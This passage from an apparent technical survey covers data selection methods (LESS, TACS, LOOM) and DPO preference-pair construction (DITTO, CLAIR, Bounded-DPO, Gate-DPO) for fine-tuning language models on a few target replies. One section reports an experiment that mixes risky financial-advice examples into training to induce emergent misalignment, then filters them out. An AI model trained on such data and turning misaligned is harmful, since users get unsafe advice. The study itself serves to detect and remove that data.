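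Gradient distance predicted task performance less consistently than it predicted target loss, though it did so well on four of the five tasks. Among models trained on the closest part, those that used EMBED outperformed those that used gradients on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher target loss. When the researchers divided the closest part into ten again, gradient distance still predicted loss, but the models' task scores were similar, so fine distinctions near the top of a ranking seem to matter little for performance.

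Part of the gap between loss and task performance probably comes from how they are measured. Loss was calculated on the target examples that guided the selection, while the task scores came from separate test questions. Loss also depends on the exact wording of a response, which accuracy scores don't measure. Nayak and colleagues suspect that example length also contributes to the gap, since the gradient method picked shorter examples than the other two. For the support team, a falling loss on its 24 replies would be weak evidence that the model writes better replies.

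The next experiment used round-robin selection throughout and tested budgets of 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, with three training runs for each.

| Task | Skill | Target examples | Best representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Reasoning | 81 | Gradients |
| Codex | Programming | 16 | No clear winner |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 8 | RDS+ |
| TyDiQA | Questions in nine languages | 9 | Gradients |
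| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 70 | Gradients |

Gradient-based selection gave the lowest target loss on all five tasks and the best task scores on three. Random subsets usually did worse than targeted selection at small budgets, but as the budget grew they often matched or beat many of the selection methods, especially on TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro.

This is partly because good matches run out. Suppose 1,000 of the team's 100,000 candidates would help with support work. With a budget of 500, a perfect selector could choose only useful examples, while a random subset would be about 1% useful. With a budget of 10,000, at most 10% of the selector's choices could be useful, and the rest would dilute them. In the experiments, the target loss sometimes rose as the budget increased.

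When every selection rule used gradients as the representation, round-robin did best at small budgets, while UOT and KNN-KDE did better at large ones. Ranking by highest similarity consistently did worse than the other rules, probably because the examples it selected were close to only some of the targets, as in the table of six candidates. LESS used a version of this rule, so some of its weak results in later comparisons may come from the rule rather than its gradients.

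These rankings depended on the pool. When Nayak and colleagues switched to another dataset, Dolci Instruct, gradients still predicted target loss well, but RDS+ and EMBED matched or beat them on the tasks. No selection rule had a consistent advantage at any budget. In some settings, even the strongest methods failed to improve on the model before fine-tuning. The team should therefore compare a model trained on any selected subset with both the original model and one trained on a random subset of the same size. TRIM, the token-matching method that beat LESS by 8.8 points on GSM8K, is another reason not to assume gradients are best.

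Gradients also take a lot of compute, because the model has to run forwards and backwards on every candidate. A much smaller model can sometimes do this instead. For Llama-2-7B, data selected by two models with 135 million parameters each matched or beat random data on all five tasks. But data selected by Pythia-160M, about the same size, did no better than random data on several.

The researchers also proved a bound that separates the sources of error. Write $S$ for the selected data, $Q$ for the target set and $T$ for the test data, and let $W(A,B)$ be the average distance that points in one set must move to match the other. Leaving out terms for sample size and for whether any one model can fit all three sets, the bound is

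$$\text{test loss} \;\le\; W(S, Q) + W(Q, T) + \text{training loss on } S$$

Selection can reduce $W(S,Q)$ but not $W(Q,T)$, the mismatch between the target set and real use, so a perfect selector working from 20 replies that all grant the request would still fail on refusals. The proof makes assumptions that language models don't satisfy and needs far more target examples than the team has, so the bound shows where error comes from but can't predict its size.

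### Limiting updates with general data

LESS chooses its data once, before the final training run. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Post-Training*, instead use the target set at every training step. The gradient on a batch of target examples, $\hat g$, gives the direction that the update should take. A batch of general data determines a set $U$ of updates that the method may make, and the method chooses the one closest to the target gradient:

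$$u = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - \hat g\|^2$$

The general data therefore acts as a regulariser, a constraint that keeps the model from overfitting to a few target examples. Suppose $U$ contains every average of $k$ gradients from the general batch. Writing $g_S$ for the average over a subset $S$, the problem is then to find the subset that minimises

$$\|g_S\|^2 - 2\,\langle g_S, \hat g\rangle$$

The dot product favours examples whose gradients align with the target gradient, as in LESS. The squared length $\|g_S\|^2$ penalises choosing examples with similar gradients, since the average gradient is longer when the individual gradients point the same way. Many existing methods approximate this problem by keeping the examples with the largest dot products and ignoring the penalty.

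Constraining the update trades variance for bias. Suppose, as before, that each target example's noise is three times as long as the true gradient $g$. A batch of $m$ target examples then has an expected squared error of $9\|g\|^2/m$, which is $0.375\|g\|^2$ for all 24 replies and $1.125\|g\|^2$ for a batch of eight. Hu and colleagues show that a small enough step of size $\eta$ lowers the true target loss on average by at least

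$$\frac{\eta}{2}\big(\|g\|^2 - \text{expected squared error}\big)$$

This guarantees some progress with all 24 replies but none with eight. Training on the general batch alone avoids the target noise but follows the wrong gradient. If the general gradient is as long as $g$ and has a cosine of 0.5 with it, its squared error as an estimate of $g$ is $\|g\|^2$, even before counting noise from the general batch. At that length, training on the general batch beats training on all 24 replies only if the cosine is above 0.81.

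Between these extremes, the method can choose one subset of the general batch for the whole model or a different subset for each group of parameters, such as a layer. A reply might provide a useful update for one layer and a poor one for another, so choosing by layer lets the method keep only the useful updates. In the table, $n$ is the size of the general batch, $P$ is the number of groups, $d$ is the number of parameters, and $\sigma^2$ bounds the noise of one target example in any one direction.

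| Update | Bias | Bound on target noise that can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| General batch only | Full mismatch with the target | 0 |
| One subset for the model | Lower or equal | $(n-1)\sigma^2/m$ |
| One subset per group | Lower or equal again | $P(n-1)\sigma^2/m$ |
| Target batch only | None | $d\sigma^2/m$ |

With 32 general examples and 32 layers, choosing one subset for all layers exposes the update to noise in at most 31 directions. Choosing a separate subset for each layer raises that limit to 992, compared with billions of directions when training on the target set alone.

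In experiments with supervised fine-tuning and two kinds of reinforcement learning, the new methods outperformed both standard training and leading data selection methods. As the theory predicts, the gains were largest where the general data differed most from the target. Standard training remained competitive where the two were similar. The new methods added little computation because the implementation compares gradients during the ordinary forward and backward pass.

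The theory assumes that every step draws fresh target examples. The support team would reuse the same 24 replies, so their errors would bias the model in the same direction each time instead of averaging out. General data limits how much those errors can affect the model but doesn't remove them, so the team would still need held-out replies to decide when to stop.

### Scoring candidates without their gradients

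The dot product in the first-order expansion is symmetric, meaning that swapping the target and the candidate leaves it unchanged. If a step on candidate $x$ would lower the loss on the target set, a step on the target set should lower the loss on $x$ by about as much. Jain and colleagues use this in Train on Validation. Writing $\theta_x$ for the parameters after a step on the candidate and $\theta_Z$ for the parameters after a step on the whole target set,

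$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[\ell(\theta; z_i) - \ell(\theta_x; z_i)\big] \;\approx\; \ell(\theta; x) - \ell(\theta_Z; x)$$

Computing the left side directly for the team's pool would take 100,000 separate training steps, each followed by a test on the 24 replies. Computing the right side requires one short round of training on the replies and measuring the loss on the pool twice, with no gradients for individual candidates.

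The full method first trains a model on a random part of the pool. After each pass, it briefly trains a copy of the model on the target set at a tenth of the learning rate and records how each remaining candidate's loss changes. Short examples tend to get extreme scores because their loss is averaged over few tokens, so the method sorts candidates into ten groups by length and picks equally from each. In the main experiments, half of the final selection was random, to add variety.

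In most of their tests, Jain and colleagues got a lower test loss than with LESS and other baselines. But Nayak and colleagues found that a lower loss doesn't guarantee better task performance. Jain and colleagues also had 1,024 target examples, over 40 times as many as the team.

Yang and colleagues question LESS's warm-up on the pool. They ran the method with six different sets of warm-up data while keeping the pool, targets and scoring rule the same. The overlap between two runs' top 500 candidates ranged from 7% to 67%. Models trained on the selections scored between 57.35 and 62.57 on TyDiQA, compared with 62.25 for training on the whole pool. Much of the apparent difference between selection methods could therefore come from an arbitrary choice of warm-up data.

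Their alternative, TACS, does the warm-up on the target set alone. It saves one copy of the model after the first pass, $\theta_1$, and another at the end, $\theta_T$, and scores each candidate by the proportion of its loss that disappears in between:

$$s(x) = \frac{\ell(\theta_1; x) - \ell(\theta_T; x)}{\ell(\theta_1; x)}$$

A candidate whose loss falls from 0.8 to 0.5 scores 0.375, while one whose loss falls from 2.0 to 1.5 scores only 0.25, even though its loss fell by more. The comparison starts after the first pass because the model may spend that pass mostly adapting to the format. TACS decides how long to train by checking whether training on part of the target set helps with the rest more than it helps with instruction following in general.

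On three tasks, TACS performed about as well as LESS and Train on Validation, while using 69% less computing time for selection than LESS and 53% less than Train on Validation. The team could also reuse the two saved models to score any other pool. But the team would lose any useful information from a warm-up on the pool, and the path would depend entirely on 24 replies. If those replies share an incidental feature, such as one writer's habits, the model learns it during the warm-up and candidates with the same feature score higher. DeGMatch's projection only partly addresses this problem.

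### Selecting without a target set

A batch of training data can also serve as its own reference. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts from methods that compare each example's gradient with the average gradient of its batch. That average includes the example itself, so an example with a large, noisy gradient scores higher because its own noise is part of the average.

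Take a batch of 64. One corrupted example has a gradient with a squared length of 128 that is unrelated to the others. Comparing it with the full average gives 128/64, or 2. A clean example has a squared length of 4 and an average dot product of 1 with the rest, so it scores (4 + 63)/64, or about 1.05. The corrupted example ranks higher. Leaving each example out of its own average corrects this:

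$$\text{score}(j) = \Big\langle g_j,\; \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} g_k \Big\rangle$$

Here $n$ is the batch size and $g_j$ is the gradient of example $j$. The corrupted example now scores 0 and the clean one scores 1. The full method, LOOM, also avoids choosing redundant examples and gives the chosen ones different weights.

Chen and colleagues trained models on four tasks, using LOOM to select 64 of the 128 examples in each batch. This beat training on whole batches by an average of 2.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.4 for Qwen2.5-7B. When they replaced 20% of the training responses with responses to other prompts, only 3.6% of the examples LOOM selected had mismatched responses.

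LOOM also beat two methods guided by held-out data by 1.6 to 2.0 points, but the conditions favoured it because the training and test data came from essentially the same task. Training on a typical example therefore already moved the model in the right direction. GREATS, one of the two methods, estimated that direction from five target examples, while LOOM averaged over the 127 other examples in the batch.

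The support team's pool is mostly about other topics, so a separate test with a mixed instruction pool is closer to the team's situation. In that test, the target set for TyDiQA had one example for each of nine languages, and the pool was mostly English. The averages in the table also cover MMLU and BBH.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, TyDiQA | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Mistral-7B, TyDiQA | Mistral-7B, average |
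|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole batch | 56.3 | 61.2 | 55.7 | 58.3 |
| LOOM, no target set | 58.9 | 63.2 | 58.4 | 60.3 |
| GREATS, with target set | 60.4 | 63.3 | 60.2 | 60.4 |
| LOOM with target set | 61.0 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 61.2 |

On TyDiQA, GREATS beat LOOM by 1.5 points with Llama and 1.8 with Mistral, because nine examples contained information about the target languages that the pool's average did not. LOOM did better on MMLU and BBH. Weighting the batch's direction and the target set's direction equally gave the best average with both models, so the two sources complement each other.

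LOOM also tends to neglect small groups of examples in a pool. When four training sets were combined, mathematics made up 5% of the data, and a model trained on LOOM's selection scored 54.3% on GSM8K, below the 55.1% from training on all the data. Comparing examples only with others from the same source raised the score to 57.9%. If support messages are a small part of the team's pool, LOOM without a target set could discard the examples the team needs.

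### Removing the examples behind a behaviour

If a score can identify the examples that teach a behaviour, removing them should weaken it. In a 2026 post, Rosser and Lee tested this on OLMo 3, an open model with public training data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
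- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal on political questions
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user.

For each behaviour, Rosser and Lee ranked the training examples in several ways. A gradient method called EK-FAC estimated each example's influence. An activation method compared how fine-tuning changed the model's internal activity on each example with how it changed that activity on questions that elicit the behaviour. A probe, a simple classifier, used the model's internal activity to separate responses with the behaviour from those without it. A language model judged each example against a written description. Rosser and Lee then removed the top-ranked 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the model and compared the result with removing the same number at random.

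Targeted removal generally did no better than random removal, except for refusals. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% of examples ranked most responsible for it didn't make the model say it less. Deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text either. Using the probe seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but the resulting model had barely learned to act as an assistant.

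The same methods worked much better when the unwanted behaviour had a distinct source. The researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They then used each method to remove half of the data.

| Removal method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
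| Gradient influence (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

Gradient influence removed more risky examples than the activation method but left about twice as much misalignment, so the number of risky examples a method removes is not enough to predict how the trained model will behave. The judge performed best but cost the most, while the probe came close for much less. This suggests that the support team could have a language model grade a sample of candidates against a written description of a good reply, then train a cheap classifier to grade the rest.

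Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the failures on ordinary behaviours. Fine-tuning might teach a behaviour through small effects spread over the whole dataset, leaving no small group of examples to remove. Or the model might already have learned the behaviour as part of an assistant persona, which almost any assistant-style training brings out. They favour the second explanation for most of the behaviours. OLMo 3's earlier training had already included instructions and reasoning examples, and fine-tuning it only on coding problems still produced most of the behaviours, including the liberal lean and the both-sides answers. Refusals didn't increase with coding data alone, but they returned when the researchers added back the examples that the judge and probe had linked to refusing.

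If that explanation is right, selection and filtering most affect behaviours that depend on particular training examples. The team could probably change how often the model refuses if they selected different data, but this might not change its habit of reassuring customers.

However, the experiment used just 1% of the original fine-tuning data and trained only a LoRA adapter. The resulting model gave usable assistant answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo model, so some changes in the behaviour scores may reflect how well each model acted as an assistant. Filtering worked somewhat better when the researchers started from an earlier version of OLMo that had not seen the instruction data, especially for the behaviour of telling users that their feelings are valid.

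## Building preference pairs from target examples for DPO

The support team can turn its 24 replies into preference pairs by having the model write the rejected responses. The result depends on whether the team's reply is better than the model's in each pair, and on how else the two replies differ.

### How DITTO builds its pairs

Shaikh and colleagues ran DITTO as follows in their main experiments.

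1. Run SFT on the demonstrations and stop when the training loss on a batch gets close to 1, before the model has fully memorised them.
2. Have the current model write ten responses to each demonstration's prompt.
3. Rank the responses to each prompt. The demonstration goes above everything the model wrote, and responses from later checkpoints (saved copies of the model during training) go above responses from earlier ones.
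4. Make ten DPO updates on pairs drawn from this ranking, then return to step 2. Training stops after four rounds.

With 7 demonstrations, the model writes 10 responses per prompt in each of 4 rounds, which gives 280 pairs in which a demonstration wins. Ranking the checkpoints against each other adds 4,200 more, because four rounds form six pairs and each pair gives 10 × 10 comparisons per prompt. Training uses only some of these, since 40 updates on batches of about 24 pairs make roughly 960 draws. Once there are earlier rounds to draw on, 70% of each batch compares a demonstration with the newest responses, 20% compares one with older responses, and 10% compares responses from two checkpoints.

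By the same count, the team's 24 replies would win 960 pairs. The pairs would still contain only 24 replies' worth of human judgment.

Shaikh and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using the emails and blog posts from their benchmark.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full DITTO | 70.1% |
| No comparisons between checkpoints | 68.1% |
| No comparisons with older responses | 63.6% |
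| All responses sampled at the start | 57.3% |
| Reference model updated every round | 45.8% |

Ranking later checkpoints above earlier ones assumes that the model improves in every round, which isn't guaranteed. Performance dipped slightly in the second round. However, these comparisons contribute the least, and fresh samples and a fixed reference model matter much more.

### Results from a handful of demonstrations

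Besides the ten people who wrote emails and blog posts, the benchmark covered ten who wrote news articles. For each author, the researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B Instruct on seven texts, with GPT-4 again as the judge.

In a more realistic test, 16 people each named four email-writing tasks and wrote two demonstrations for two of them. They could start from a GPT-4 draft, and they typically changed nearly half of it. They then compared emails for the other two tasks without knowing which method had produced them, making 320 comparisons in all. The table gives each method's average win rate against the others.

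| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles | User study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4, participant's own prompt | – | – | 46.9% |
| GPT-4, demonstrations in the prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| Mistral, demonstrations in the prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% | – |
| Mistral, SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% | – |
| Mistral, SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| Mistral, DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |

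SPIN, an earlier method, also pairs examples with the model's own responses, but it updates the reference model during training and normally uses thousands of examples. DITTO's lead was statistically significant in every comparison except the one against GPT-4 with demonstrations on the emails and blog posts.

Demonstrations also worked better than ordinary preference labels, at least for one person. One of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and then labelled 500 pairs of responses from the original model. DPO on those 500 pairs did not bring the model closer to DITTO's performance with four demonstrations. Sampling the pairs from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations helped, but 500 pairs were still too few to match DITTO. The demonstrations included a lab email about "EYE SCREAM", and a labeller cannot prefer text like that if the model never generates it.

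DITTO damaged the model's other abilities. After DITTO training, one author's model fell from 31% to 13% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Some models replied that they had no idea how to write code. DITTO had trained only a LoRA add-on, so the researchers could switch the add-on off for tasks unlike the demonstrations, which restored the score to 31%. The support team could likewise use its add-on only for customer messages.

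### When the target is not the better reply

DITTO's labels are correct only on average. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that a person's writing can be better than the model's overall without every demonstration being better than every sample.

A wrong label has no effect if the model writes the target reply word for word, because the two halves of the DPO gradient cancel. If the model writes an equally good reply in other words, DPO makes that good reply less likely. Targets that contain mistakes do the most harm. Suppose the company extends its limit on claims from 30 days to 45, and four of the team's replies still cite the old limit. Any sample that gives the new limit is then labeled as rejected when it is paired with one of those replies, and further sampling only produces more pairs with the same error.

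Ordinary preference data offers some protection against this because people don't always prefer the same reply. If agents preferred the target 80% of the time and the model's reply 20%, the reward difference that best fits their choices would be $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4. In DITTO's data, the target is always labeled as preferred, so the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. The share of wrong labels also rises as the model improves, reaching about half once it writes as well as the team. DITTO's performance fell after more than six rounds, which the researchers attribute to overfitting, but wrong labels may have contributed.

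D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tested what happens when the chosen responses are mostly worse than what the model already writes. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 32,000 pairs in which about 80% of the chosen responses came from weaker models. They evaluated it on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, and reported the best of 18 checkpoints. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the score by 1.95 points, while DPO raised it by 1.10. A loss designed to make both responses less likely, but the rejected one more so, raised it by 2.70. However, a judge had confirmed that each chosen response was better than the rejected one. If a team pairs a weak target with a better response from its model, the preference label will be wrong.

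The team can check for this with only 72 comparisons. Two agents could compare each of the 24 targets with three replies from the model, without being told which is which. The team should rewrite any target that loses, and it can keep the results as real preference pairs.

### Telltale differences

Even when the labels are correct, the model may learn the wrong distinction. If people write all the chosen replies and the model writes all the rejected ones, any feature that distinguishes human writing from the model's will also distinguish chosen replies from rejected ones.

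Suppose the model often opens with "I hope this message finds you well" and no target does. Take a pair in which a target is preferred and a model response with that opening is rejected. With $\beta = 0.1$, making the opening $e^{40}$ times less likely would cut the pair's loss from 0.69 to 0.018, even if nothing else changed. The pair's weight in the gradient would fall from 0.5 to 0.018, so it would then have almost no further effect on how the model handles refunds or delivery dates.

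Differences of this sort are easy to find. When Shaikh and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge, it picked an author's real text over another person's 82% of the time and over GPT-4's own 99% of the time. The difference between a person and a model was therefore easier to detect than the difference between two people, although only the second identifies the author.

The DITTO benchmark can't show whether this is a problem, because its goal was to sound like a particular person, which includes removing stock phrases. For the support team, removing them is at best a small part of the goal, and a model could sound exactly like Priya while granting claims it should refuse. The opening round of SFT should help, since it makes the model's samples more like the targets before the two are compared.

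A more direct solution is to make the two replies in each pair nearly identical. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did this with Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). The model being trained writes a response, which becomes the rejected one. A stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, then improves it with as few changes as possible, and the revision becomes the chosen response. In one example, the revision corrected a count of Paris restaurants from two to three but kept the answer's outline.

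The researchers compared CLAIR with pairs whose chosen response GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch, and with pairs of responses from the model being trained, which GPT-4 Turbo judged. Overlap is the share of the distinct tokens in a pair that appear in both responses. The last two columns give the change in MixEval-Hard score at the best checkpoint. APO-zero, the researchers' own loss, separately raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, instead of acting only on the difference between them.

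| Source of the pairs | Overlap | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answer by GPT-4 Turbo over the model's own | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 |
| Two of the model's own answers, judged | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| CLAIR revision over the model's own answer | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 |

The pairs in the top row, which match a better writer's answer with the model's own, are closest to what the support team would build. DPO on these pairs made the model worse, although SFT on the same chosen answers raised its score by 2.45 points. GPT-4 Turbo supplied the chosen answers for both the top and bottom rows, so its ability can't explain the difference between them. The result supports minimal contrasts, but CLAIR clearly outperformed judged pairs only with APO-zero, and the judged pairs did better with DPO.

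The team could apply the idea by having agents correct the model's drafts, changing only what is wrong. Each corrected draft would become a new target. Alternatively, the team could keep its 24 replies and damage copies of them. For example, an agent could copy the reply that refuses a claim made on day 31 and change only the refusal, turning it into a refund. Five damaged copies of each reply would make 120 pairs, and the two replies in each pair would not differ in tone or authorship. This works only if the damage resembles mistakes the model makes, so the team should read some of the model's drafts first.

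### How the chosen reply loses probability

CLAIR's weak result with DPO may be related to a problem in the loss itself. In this example, both replies in a pair have a log-probability of −50 under the reference model, and $\beta$ is again 0.1. The margin in this table is $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-ratios.

| Chosen reply | Rejected reply | Margin | DPO loss | Probability of the chosen reply |
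|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | −50 | 0 | 0.693 | Unchanged |
| −10 | −50 | 4 | 0.018 | $e^{40}$ times higher |
| −50 | −90 | 4 | 0.018 | Unchanged |
| −60 | −100 | 4 | 0.018 | $e^{10}$ times lower |

The last three rows have the same loss, but in the final one, training has made the liked reply about 22,000 times less likely. This effect is called likelihood displacement, and a team that watched only the loss would think training had gone well.

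Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when it happens. Write $g_w$ for the gradient of the chosen reply's log-probability and $g_l$ for that of the rejected reply. A small DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, so the log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big)$$

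$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is a positive number that depends on the step size, $\beta$ and the weight of the pair. Each change depends on both gradients, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. If the gradients are at right angles, the dot product is zero, and the chosen reply rises while the rejected one falls. The more closely they align, the more the replies move together. In this table the changes are in units of $C$.

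| Length of $g_w$ | Length of $g_l$ | Cosine | Chosen reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.5 | +1.5 | −17.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.8 | −3 | −13 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.8 | +13 | +3 |

The gap between the replies widens in every row, so the loss falls. The chosen reply becomes less likely whenever the cosine exceeds the ratio of the two lengths, which is 3/5 in the top two rows. In the bottom row both replies become more likely, so if the rejected reply promised compensation that the company doesn't pay, DPO has made that promise more likely.

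When Yuan and colleagues trained models on pairs of summaries, the chosen and rejected summaries both became more likely overall for Mistral 7B and less likely overall for Llama-3 8B. They report that the gradient for the rejected response often has the larger norm, which makes both responses less likely.

Yuan and colleagues also show, in simplified settings, that the dot product grows as the two responses share more tokens, which counts against minimal contrasts. An identical opening adds the same amount to $\|g_w\|^2$ and to $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$, so it isn't harmful in itself. The trouble more likely comes from the text from the first difference onwards, where the same words follow slightly different contexts and have similar but unequal gradients. They therefore suggest training on only the tokens that matter, or rescaling the two gradients to a common length.

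The CLAIR results fit this account. The revisions shared the most text with the rejected answers, and training on them gained 0.55 points with DPO but 7.65 with a loss that explicitly raises the probability of the chosen response. On a later version of the same test, the gains were much closer, at 5.05 with DPO and 5.95 with the other loss, so the evidence is only suggestive. If the team uses damaged copies of its replies as the rejected responses, it should at least choose a loss that keeps the probability of the chosen ones from falling.

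### Remedies

The simplest protection is to add the SFT loss on the chosen reply to the DPO loss, multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha$. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that this is hard to balance. The gradient that raises the chosen reply then has a weight of

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big) + \alpha$$

With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the DPO part starts at 0.05 and shrinks as the margin grows, while the SFT part stays at 1. The chosen reply's probability rises mostly because of SFT, so a team with 24 replies again risks having the model memorise them. A much smaller $\alpha$ doesn't fix the original problem.

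Their alternative, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the loss can improve through lowering the rejected reply. It replaces the rejected reply's probability with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

The mixture's probability for the rejected reply can't fall below $(1-\lambda)$ times the reference probability, however unlikely the reply becomes under the trained model. Take the pair that moved from (−50, −50) to (−60, −100), with $\lambda = 0.5$. The mixture's log-probability stops at about −50.7, so the margin is 0.1 × (−60 + 50.7), or −0.93, and the loss is 1.26, up from 0.69 at the start. Bounded-DPO's loss therefore rises on this pair, while DPO's falls close to zero.

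Cho and colleagues prove that if every step lowers the loss on a single pair, the chosen reply keeps at least $(1-\lambda)$ of its original probability, which here is half. With many pairs, a step that lowers the average loss can raise the loss on one of them, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, take a different approach and weaken the push against a rejected reply once it is already improbable. Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected reply's log-ratio by

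$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.1)\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the reply's tokens. At $s = 0.2$ the gate is 0.99 and the update is almost ordinary DPO. At $s = 0.05$ it is 0.08. Another version bases $s$ on the reply's least likely tokens instead.

Several remedies were compared on a small model, Pythia-410M, trained on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a public set of human preferences. The table gives changes in log-probability relative to the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

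| Method | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Extended SFT, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, whole response | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, least likely tokens | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

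A fall of 11.90 in log-probability means DPO made the chosen responses about 150,000 times less likely. Extended SFT beforehand didn't help, nor did DPO-Shift, which weakens the rejected term by the same factor for every pair. IPO and Cal-DPO, which train toward a fixed target instead of an ever-larger gap between chosen and rejected responses, did much better. Gate-DPO raised the probability of chosen responses in all eight combinations of model and dataset that Mouiche and Bahi tried.

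The problem's severity varies widely. On the same data, plain DPO lowered the chosen responses' log-probability by 6.24 for Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. It is also less clear how much the remedies improve the models' responses. On 30 prompts, AI judges preferred the gated models' responses in 52% to 69% of comparisons, depending on the model, loss and judge.

The team can track the log-probability of its chosen replies throughout training, preferably on a few held-out examples, and change the loss only if the log-probability falls.

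### Better targets or better rejections

With a day to work on its pairs, the team could improve the 24 targets or collect more convincing rejected replies. Pan and colleagues provide the best evidence for improving the targets. In their UltraFeedback results, the quality of the chosen response mattered far more than that of the rejected one. A wider quality gap could have explained this, because improving the chosen response while keeping the rejected one at the bottom also moves the two further apart.

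They therefore scored every response with a reward model and built pairs that separated the effect of the chosen response's quality from the effect of the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap about the same raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with the same chosen responses raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. The same pattern appeared on a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, where improving the chosen response from low to best raised the score from 15.2 to 20.9, while changing the rejected response left it between 19.2 and 20.9.

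The same paper explains why DPO with fresh samples from the model behaves so much like SFT. At the start of training, every pair has a weight of about one half, so the average gradient is half of $\beta$ times the difference between two terms, one for the chosen replies and one for the rejected ones. The rejected term averages to zero. The model's probabilities must add up to 1, and pushing down each reply in proportion to how often the model writes it has no net effect. What remains is the SFT gradient on the chosen replies. The next term in the expansion is a pull towards the reference model:

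$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big)$$

After training on Open Assistant 2, DPO scored 19.0 on AlpacaEval 2 and SFT scored 18.7. On the other four benchmarks, their scores were within a point of each other for both datasets.

This seems to conflict with DITTO's results, which beat SFT by 8.6 to 14.9 points. However, the theory assumes unlimited fresh samples, whereas DITTO draws ten per prompt, uses them for ten updates and keeps reusing old ones. Removing the old samples lowered its performance by 6.5 points. Pan and colleagues also had thousands of prompts. With only seven demonstrations, SFT overfits quickly, and the pull towards the reference model and the comparisons with varied samples probably help mainly by limiting this overfitting.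 DITTO's advantage may therefore shrink as the target set grows.

Rejected replies that never change have a different effect. If the rejected replies all come from the reference model, Pan and colleagues' formula for the lowest point of the DPO loss becomes

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

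where $\pi_w$ is the distribution of chosen replies. With $\beta = 1$ this is simply $\pi_w$, so the model would learn to write like the team. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is raised to the tenth power. Suppose 60% of good replies and 30% of the model's replies open with an apology, and the two sets are otherwise alike. At the lowest point of the loss, the model would apologise more than 99.99% of the time.

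Training stops long before that, but it moves in that direction, and an incidental feature of the targets becomes stronger in the model's output than in the targets. With fresh samples, the push weakens as the model's rate of apology approaches 60%. This may partly explain why DITTO lost 12.8 points when it drew all its samples at the start.

None of this makes up for a weak target set. When Pan and colleagues took the rejected responses in 10% of the pairs from the model, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with good chosen responses, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones.

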